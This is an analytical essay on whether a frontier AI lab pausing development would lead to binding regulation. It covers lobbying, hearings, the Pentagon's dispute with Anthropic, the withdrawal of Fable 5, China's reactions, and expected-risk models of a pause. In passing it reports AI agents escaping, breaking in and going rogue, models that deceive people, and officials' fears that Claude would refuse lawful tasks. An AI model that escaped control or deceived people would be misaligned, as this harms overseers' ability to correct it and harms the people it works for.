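Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later its quarterly spending had reached $2.11 million, compared with $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that Nvidia used a different accounting method, so its figure isn't exactly comparable.

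A paused lab could easily afford to keep lobbying at this level. Anthropic's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 cost about 0.01 per cent of its revenue for that quarter. Larger technology companies also have far more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) reported that six big AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026. Alphabet and Meta had 174 of them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had the other 133.

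Elections cost much more than lobbying. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

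Public First's spending shows that the campaign for regulation has money, but depends heavily on one lab for it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he said that all the money was on the side of no regulation. If a long pause ruined that lab's finances, the campaign would lose its largest known donor. A lab that planned to stop could guard against this by first endowing an independent foundation. For example, a $1 billion endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would provide $40 million annually.

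It is unclear how much influence the election money bought. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. In a contested New York primary, Public First spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost.

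Money from the AI industry can also backfire. Bores later called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). By the general election, both groups had largely stopped supporting candidates directly. Leading the Future had angered the White House in 2025 by hiring a Democratic strategist. An unnamed person familiar with President Trump's thinking called the hire "a slap in the face" (Popular Information, *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*).

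### Who gets a hearing

A company can have access to policymakers without a leading model. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025, and that the president relaxed a ban on selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China in July and lifted it in December. The timing doesn't prove that the meetings changed his mind. Nvidia also makes chips that every frontier lab wants, and a lab that had paused development would have nothing as hard to replace.

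Having a leading model doesn't guarantee that the government will be receptive to a lab. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying Congress in May 2025 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, and that White House officials had come to see the company as an obstacle. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the plan. Many state officials and campaigners had also opposed it, so Anthropic can't take sole credit. But the company was on the winning side of a major policy fight without the president's support, at a time when it was worth about $60 billion, less than a twentieth of its later market value.

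Spending on lobbying doesn't explain invitations to testify either. In July 2023, when Anthropic's lobbying budget was still tiny, a Senate subcommittee heard from Amodei alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 2026 legislators often wanted labs to account for their conduct more than to give advice. In August, 29 House Democrats demanded answers from OpenAI about its agents' break-ins, 22 sent a similar letter to Anthropic, and both groups called for hearings (Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). A lab that paused would probably face fewer such demands, but that would do little to reduce its influence.

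Official agreements favour companies that build or supply frontier systems. The White House Accord is for companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that could become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Anthropic has already signed, so it would probably keep its place for some time after pausing development, but its views on controls for models stronger than its own would gradually carry less weight.

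### Speaking from outside the industry

Some legislators have preferred to hear from people who don't work for a lab. On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He scheduled no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, as Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

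Three weeks later the New York City Council heard from both groups. Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send witnesses only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of the companies present could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Coxon, by contrast, said that in his own judgement humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

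These speakers got a hearing because they were independent, but no law has come of it yet. Sanders invited members of both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean report. Kennedy said even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously. He had tried to speed up his own bill to keep AI agents under human control, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it.

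A lab would find it hard to match Hinton's authority, which rests on a Nobel Prize and decades of research. It would also be less independent while it still had models to sell and shareholders to satisfy. But it would have evidence that former employees usually lack, because people who resign lose access to internal documents and often have to keep what they know confidential. A company can publish its own incident records, explain how it trained its models, and let outsiders study them.

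A lab without a newer model of its own could still test the models that rivals release, but it would know little about the stronger ones they keep for internal use, which may be the most dangerous. Cotra's case suggests that the lab could still learn about them, since she could tell senators about recent events at OpenAI without building models herself. But rivals would hesitate to give access to their internal models to a lab that might soon compete with them again, because they already fear that evaluators will carry secrets between companies. A lab that had left the frontier permanently would be less of a threat, and might be able to work as an evaluator.

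### How quickly a lab's knowledge dates

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. Suppose a lab stops with a three-month lead, in line with Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American labs. Suppose also that the length of the tasks its rivals' models can complete keeps doubling every four months. If a law takes T months, rivals will be T − 3 months ahead by then, and their models will handle tasks 2^((T − 3)/4) times as long as the stopped lab's best model can. The next table applies this formula to the time earlier measures took.

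| Measure | Period counted | Months | Rivals' position by then | Length of rivals' tasks relative to the lab's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on early access | Mythos announcement to order, April to June 2026 | About 2 | Still behind | Shorter |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction to signature, January to September 2025 | About 9 | 6 months ahead | 2.8 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction to signature, March to December 2025 | About 9 | 6 months ahead | 2.8 times |
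| SB 53, counting the vetoed bill before it | First bill to signature, February 2024 to September 2025 | About 20 | 17 months ahead | 19 times |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force, April 2021 to August 2024 | About 39 | 36 months ahead | 512 times |

The last figure assumes that the trend lasts for three years, which it may not, but the problem arises over the shorter periods too. A lab that stopped when legislators introduced a bill like SB 53 would have the strongest model for the first third of the process and a clearly outdated one by the time the governor signed. The New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction, so officials would have to work out how to apply it to systems the lab had never seen.

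Congress may take longer than the states. In September 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, still couldn't say whether the parties would agree. The Senate had spent much of the summer in recess while reports of rogue AI agents accumulated (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

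Legislators don't always need the newest knowledge. Someone who left a lab two years earlier could still give good advice on rules like the RAISE Act's, because those rules concern how companies work more than what the latest model can do. But to write a rule that stops training at a particular level of capability, legislators must know roughly where the frontier is. The EU had to add duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act during negotiations because ChatGPT appeared after the original proposal.

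Legislators are also becoming less dependent on the labs for expertise. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House in November 2026. Before stopping, a lab could brief them and help draft a bill while its knowledge was still current, then spend its last months as a leading developer answering questions about the bill. This would preserve more influence than stopping first and waiting for Congress to ask for advice.

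## How national-security officials might react

Legislators who hear that a technology is dangerous mostly ask whether to allow it, but defence and intelligence officials also ask who will have it first. If a leading lab stopped because its models were becoming dangerously powerful, a security official could fully believe the lab and conclude that the United States must have such models before China does. In July 2026, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared AI development to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported.

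According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, some Chinese commentators argue that when American technology companies stress national security to show how important they are, they strengthen the US government's claim to control their technology.

### When a warning becomes a reason to race

A hypothetical example shows how an official could reach this conclusion. She thinks that a very powerful AI system may be possible, and compares two policies for the whole country. If the United States carries on, it builds the system first with 80 per cent probability, and an adversary does so with 20 per cent. If it pauses, the adversary builds the system with 60 per cent probability and nobody does with 40 per cent. She counts 100 units of harm if the builder loses control of the system, whoever the builder is, and 60 if an adversary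 builds it and keeps control. Let c be the chance that the builder loses control. If the system is possible, she expects this much harm:

- from carrying on, 100c + 0.2 × 60(1 − c) = 12 + 88c;
- from pausing, 0.6 × (100c + 60(1 − c)) = 36 + 24c.

Pausing is better only if c is above 37.5 per cent. An official who puts c at 10 per cent expects 20.8 units of harm from carrying on and 38.4 from pausing if the system is possible. Suppose a lab's pause raises her estimate of the probability that the system is possible from 20 to 60 per cent. If she still puts c at 10 per cent, the expected advantage of carrying on triples from 3.5 units to 10.6.

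A lab that wants security officials to slow down therefore needs evidence that developers can't control such systems. Evidence that the systems are powerful could backfire. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found mainly showed how capable it was, while the escape of OpenAI's agents in July was evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

Her choice also depends on how likely the adversary would be to build the system after an American pause. If that probability is only 20 per cent, the expected harm from pausing falls to 12 + 8c, which is never more than the harm from carrying on.

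These figures are for a national pause. If one American lab stopped while others continued, the US lead over China would shrink much less, particularly if the lab's researchers and chips went to American rivals. Security officials might then see little reason to interfere, but they would have more reason to object if the signal worked and other American labs began to stop too.

### What officials could do

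American officials have several ways to respond to a lab that stops or refuses to cooperate. The table starts with the easiest.

| Measure | Legal basis | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Move contracts to rivals | Ordinary procurement law, which generally lets agencies end contracts for convenience | The agency must pay for work already done and can't punish a contractor for protected speech |
| Exclude the lab as a supply-chain risk | Two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Covers government systems and contractors' work on them, but not private sales |
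| Compel the lab to supply the government | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Probably stronger for existing products than for new ones |
| Restrict exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Controls who receives a model, but can't make a lab build one |
| Take over models or computing facilities | No general peacetime power | Needs authority from Congress, and compensation for the owner |

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. The government could probably use it to demand priority access to a model that a lab already sells. It is much less clear that an order could make a lab train a new model, because the rules generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. In February 2026 Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened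 to use the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military use. He pointed out that officials were treating Claude as essential to national security while threatening to label the company a security risk. Officials eventually chose to exclude the company.

Export controls can take effect faster. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. The controls generally don't cover material already freely published.

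Seizure is the hardest measure to justify legally. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. One law still lets the president take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but it refers to articles and materials, and no court has decided whether those terms cover AI models. Officials who seized a model's weights could run the model, but they would need willing researchers to build a better one.

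### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already an important military supplier when the dispute began. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that the company introduced Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, in June 2025. The next month it won a Defense Department contract, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for use on classified government networks.

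Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept all lawful uses. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which sides with the Pentagon, adds that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Officials worried that Claude might also refuse during an operation.

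On 27 February 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In March the government formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to prohibit contractors from using Anthropic's products, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

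Rivals gained new work within two months. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The military might have made some of these agreements anyway, since it was buying more AI of every kind.

Replacing Claude took longer. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic collapsed. On 11 September, more than six months after Trump's directive, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified work to other suppliers by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A lab whose products are deep inside government systems therefore has some bargaining power for a few months.

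Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on the first designation, which was made under § 3252. That law is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them.

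On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under § 4713. That law covers actions by "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system, so the government did not have to show malice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from performing national-security functions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

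The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he explained this by saying Anthropic wouldn't allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. That complaint is broader than the two restrictions Anthropic describes. In May, however, Michael had called its Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could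 find and repair software flaws. Officials were excluding the company while taking a close interest in its most dangerous model.

Anthropic kept training and selling models throughout the dispute, so this was not a voluntary pause, but the company did give something up for a stated principle. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude") notes that this is the company's own estimate.

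The appeals court's reasoning suggests that proof of sincerity may not win officials over. The majority ruled against Anthropic even though it had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it held that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

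Officials' ability to use the same law against a lab that paused would depend on what the lab stopped doing. The Pentagon feared that software it relied on would fail to do a lawful task. Officials would have little reason to fear this from a lab that stopped training new models but kept its promises to support existing ones. They would have much more reason if the lab closed, but it would then have no contracts to lose.

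### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and the government forced it to withdraw them within three days. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on anonymous sources in the administration, describes what led officials to act. Anthropic had assured the government that Fable was safe. But on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House he was concerned that people could bypass the model's guardrails.

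The next morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the response. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, with several tense calls to Amodei. When that failed, they imposed export controls.

The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The company had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide, including for Americans, according to Wang and Zhang (2026) in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion article in the state-run China Daily. By the end of June, the White House was also pushing for limits on OpenAI's latest models, and critics were attacking the sudden change of policy (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).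 Anthropic was able to release a successor, Fable 5.1, at the start of September.

Officials wanted more caution than Anthropic did and forced the company to hold back finished models while its development work continued, so this wasn't a voluntary pause either. But the episode is the best evidence that American officials can restrict frontier AI quickly once they are persuaded. They acted within about a day of Jassy's warning and didn't wait for Congress.

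A specific weakness in one model persuaded officials, without any company making a sacrifice. Jassy's warning also went against Amazon's interest as an investor in Anthropic, although he was answering a request from the administration. A lab that wants officials to act may therefore do better to give a partner or investor evidence that they can confirm.

The officials' motives are less encouraging for anyone who wants a general slowdown. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports that they acted partly because they suspected that people in China had gained access. An official can consistently want both to keep a dangerous model away from China and to have American labs build a stronger one as soon as possible.

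### What officials have said about slowing down

American leaders responded to Amodei's September essay mainly by talking about China. On 13 September, the day after the essay was published, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, who had helped force Fable's withdrawal, said labs should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important.

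On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the voluntary White House Accord with the leading labs and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

If Anthropic paused, officials who opposed the decision could quote the company's own statements against it. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Amodei warned in a September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and in November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's best answer would be that other American labs were still ahead of China, but officials could then reply that the pause had changed nothing.

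All these official statements are about a general slowdown, and none of the speakers had seen a frontier lab stop all capability work. Politicians also talk more in public about winning than about the risks they discuss in private. The administration's willingness to negotiate with China is some evidence that it takes those risks seriously.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

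No pause produced this agreement, and Amodei's essay didn't start the process. By 31 August both governments already expected to hold talks on AI before the summit, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had demanded that the United States first prove that its AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The dialogue could still make a later pause more useful. The two governments could use the talks to discuss a lab's evidence of danger, and if China also agreed to hold back, American officials would have less reason to race.

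### How China might read a pause

Chinese leaders could treat an American pause as an opening to catch up or as a trick. So far, Chinese commentators have mostly suspected a trick. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aims were to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

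The Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Ma Jihua, who studies the telecoms industry, predicted that "no company will actually slow down", because each wanted the others to slow down while it continued. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Fudan's June analysis had similarly noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 only five days after calling for a joint pause.

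These are reactions to words, and a lab that actually stopped would prove Ma's prediction wrong. In the same essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which Beijing was bound to resent. Chinese readers had good reason to think he wanted to slow China down more than the United States. A lab could make its pause more believable in Beijing by not pairing it with a request for export controls, but it might then lose support in Washington, where officials want to hear how the United States will stay ahead.

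Chinese state media were friendlier when Anthropic refused military demands. In March, China Daily's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) used the Pentagon dispute to discuss the dangers of military AI and reported experts' calls for clear international limits. Beijing has an interest in praising a refusal that restricts the American military, so this difference in coverage is weak evidence of whether costly acts impress Chinese officials.

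There is also some common ground on safety. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes a China Daily commentary that accused Amodei and his supporters of trying "to blunt China's AI advance" but also urged the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may develop beyond human control and needs monitoring.

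China would gain less from one lab's pause than American officials might fear. Its developers are already close behind, and they would still have to overtake the other American labs. The 2026 Stanford AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. If Amodei is right that some Chinese developers copy Claude through distillation, a pause by Anthropic would also leave them without stronger Claude models to copy, though they could copy another company's models instead.

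Foreign governments may also mistake a pause for secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project. Spies told the Soviet government much more than the letter did, so it was only one influence on the decision. An American lab that announced a pause and then published less could arouse the same suspicion. Chinese officials couldn't tell from outside whether the lab had stopped training or moved its work onto classified networks.

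## When the signal is worth its cost

A lab considering a pause has to weigh the chance that it will prompt binding rules against the risk of handing its lead to less careful developers. A simple calculation shows how likely those rules must be for a pause to reduce risk on average.

### A decision rule

Let q be the amount by which a pause raises the probability of binding rules. Let G be the risk of catastrophe that those rules would remove, and L the risk that the pause would add if it failed and others took the lead, both in percentage points. The pause lowers risk by G with probability q and raises it by L with probability 1 − q. It therefore lowers expected risk if qG > (1 − q)L, or

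q > L / (G + L).

Suppose the rules would remove 5 points of risk and a failed pause would add 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5/5.5, or about 9 per cent. If a failed pause also has a 20 per cent chance of provoking a security backlash that adds another 1 point, L, the expected risk added by a failed pause, rises to 0.7 and the threshold to about 12 per cent.

These thresholds are harder to meet than they may sound, because all five links in the signalling argument must hold. If the links were equally likely to hold, each would need a 62 per cent chance for the whole chain to reach 9 per cent, and 66 per cent for it to reach 12 per cent.

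People who accept the same rule can reach opposite answers, because they disagree about G and L. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| View | G | L | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules would help a lot, and the lab's lead matters little | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| The same, with a possible security backlash | 5 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Rules would help little | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The careful lab's lead matters greatly | 5 | 5 | 50% |
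| Rules would help little, and the lead matters greatly | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |

Only the ratio of G to L affects the threshold. Someone who comes to think AI is ten times as dangerous, and multiplies both G and L by ten, gets the same threshold. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe and still agree about a pause.

#### How much the rules would help

A pause might lead to several kinds of rules, some much more useful than others. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of producing an international agreement that reduces risk by 5 points, and a 10 per cent chance of producing a national law that reduces it by 1 point. The total chance of rules is 12 per cent, which is above the first threshold in the table. But the expected gain is only 0.2 points, while the expected loss is 0.44 points (0.88 × 0.5), so the pause isn't worth it.

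The gain from a national law could be modest. Eli Lifland modelled the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, and estimates that if every model improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two months. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On his view, a pause that led only to the waiting period would have a small G.

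Some rules might increase risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent responsible scaling policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, compared two possible American pauses in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought a law against training runs larger than existing ones would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, partly because it would show other countries that the threat was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

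#### How much the lab's lead matters

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky argues that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the current political climate, he expects a pause to energise other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. He has a personal stake in the question because he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

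Advocates of a pause can argue that L is small. If AI is easy to control, any leading developer will control it, because even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own product. If AI is almost impossible to control, a careful company will fail too. So who leads matters mainly between these extremes, where a little more skill or caution would prevent a disaster. But that middle range could be large, and the argument doesn't cover people who misuse an AI that works as intended.

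A company's leaders are also poor judges of L. A reader commenting on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pointed out that leaders can justify racing just by believing that they have better safety methods than their competitors and care more. Leaders of several companies could believe this at once, and they can't all be right.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is a reason to expect a large L. He also believes companies can build AI safely, which is a reason to expect little from rules that stop everyone. His third reason is AI's great benefits, which the calculation leaves out. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, he and the proponents would disagree mainly about q and L. If he said no, even a pause certain to lead to a worldwide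 halt would be a mistake by his standards.

#### When a pause makes rules less likely

Karnofsky also gives a reason to think q could be negative. Other companies may be more willing to accept a general slowdown if they don't expect to win without one. A leading lab can credibly offer them a draw, but it has less to offer once it has paused and fallen behind. If its absence also makes rivals more confident, a pause could reduce the chance of binding rules, and then no value of G would justify pausing.

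However, rules may come even without a pause. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, and the rules would remove the danger from rivals taking the lead, the threshold falls from 9 per cent to about 6 per cent, because the pause could do harm in fewer cases.

### Pausing early or waiting

Those who want a pause as soon as possible argue that nobody can stop development at exactly the right moment. Governments and companies would need time to stop, and models would keep improving in the meantime. Officials forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days in June 2026, but that affected finished models. Stopping development at several companies would take longer, and reaching an agreement with China would take longer still.

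An early pause could also make later ones easier. Many people oppose a pause partly because they think it is impossible, and an actual pause would prove them wrong. One critic in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that a short pause in the last few years would not have been useful on its own, but would have made later pauses much more likely. Lifland sees similar value in Anthropic's 14-day wait because it was practice in slowing down.

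A lab that paused alone would gain only some of this practice. It could learn how to reassign staff and decide when to restart, but governments would learn little about how to monitor several companies that don't trust one another. The pause might also set a bad precedent if the lab lost its position and no other lab followed.

Pausing earlier also avoids some risks that a later pause can't remove. *We're Not Ready* points out that thieves could steal a model's weights and spread them widely, and that people could later use new post-training methods to make the stolen model more dangerous. A lab can't recall stolen copies by pausing, so each more capable model it trains before it pauses adds to this risk.

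#### What a lab gains by waiting

The main reason to delay a pause is to have better evidence. Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the period when a company can't convincingly show either safety or danger. He expects Anthropic to stay in it for a long time, and thinks most people would see a pause during that time as crying wolf. A reader of the fictional report *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* quotes Amodei as saying that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

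Researchers would also have stronger models to study during a later pause. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei called the 2023 open letter premature and compared studying the safety of models from that time to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky disagreed in 2023, writing that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models. The disagreement matters less now because today's models can act as agents and deceive people.

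A later pause may also find more support inside other labs, if more of their researchers are worried by then and press their employers to join. This is a good reason to wait if researchers' concern is growing faster than rivals' models are improving. Otherwise, the researchers may become convinced only when there is little time left to act.

People who favour waiting also doubt that practice always helps. They suspect that the Covid-19 pandemic taught scientists a lot but left the public less willing to accept restrictions. The comparison is weak, since a halt to AI development would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown. But an early pause that let China catch up, without visibly making anyone safer, could cause resentment.

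#### If the signal works only once

A lab may not be able to repeat a long pause with the same effect. The first full stop by a frontier developer would be news around the world, and a second would be less surprising. The lab would also have given up its lead during the first pause, so observers would have more reason to suspect that it was stopping because it had fallen behind.

Suppose a lab can pause convincingly only once. A pause now has a 15 per cent chance of leading to rules, and a pause in a year has a 20 per cent chance because the evidence will be clearer. With G at 5 and L at 0.5, the expected reductions in risk are:

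- now: 0.15 × 5 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.325 points;
- in a year: 0.20 × 5 − 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.6 points.

The pause already passes the 9 per cent threshold, but waiting until next year is better only if the opportunity has more than a 54 per cent chance of lasting (0.325/0.6). It may not last, because a rival may overtake the lab or a disaster may come first. With leads of only a few months, a lab that is ahead today has no strong reason to expect to be ahead in a year.

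### When a pause ends and nothing has changed

If a lab pauses and then resumes, and nothing terrible happens, observers may conclude that it raised a false alarm. Suppose they think the lab's alarms are equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The danger behind a pause is real 80 per cent of the time if the alarms are reliable and 10 per cent of the time if they are not. Observers would then give the danger behind the first pause a 45 per cent chance of being real.

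Suppose they also expect a real danger to cause visible harm half the time after the lab resumes. When no harm appears, they lower the chance that the lab's alarms are reliable from 50 to 39 per cent. At its next pause, they see a 37 per cent chance of real danger. If no harm follows that pause either, they see a 30 per cent chance at the third.

The lab can prevent most of this loss by showing that it fixed something during the pause. Observers would then expect little harm even if the danger had been real. If they put the chance of harm after a repair at only 10 per cent, one uneventful pause lowers their estimate only from 45 to 44 per cent. A lab that stops because of a general worry can't easily show that it has fixed the problem, so its credibility is more at risk.

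A failed pause might also discourage other labs. Karnofsky had a similar concern about the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, which he thought could allow the company to carry on if less careful rivals were racing ahead. Some people expected that invoking the clause would cause productive public alarm, but he feared that nobody would react and that other developers would learn they could drop safety commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

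Development could also speed up sharply after a pause. *We're Not Ready* warns that this could follow a temporary ban that covers large training runs but leaves companies free to improve their algorithms, post-training and hardware. If the ban ended because people thought its supporters had "cried wolf", companies could apply all those improvements at once, and the international race might become more intense than before. A single lab that stopped only its largest runs could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

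### Comparing designs

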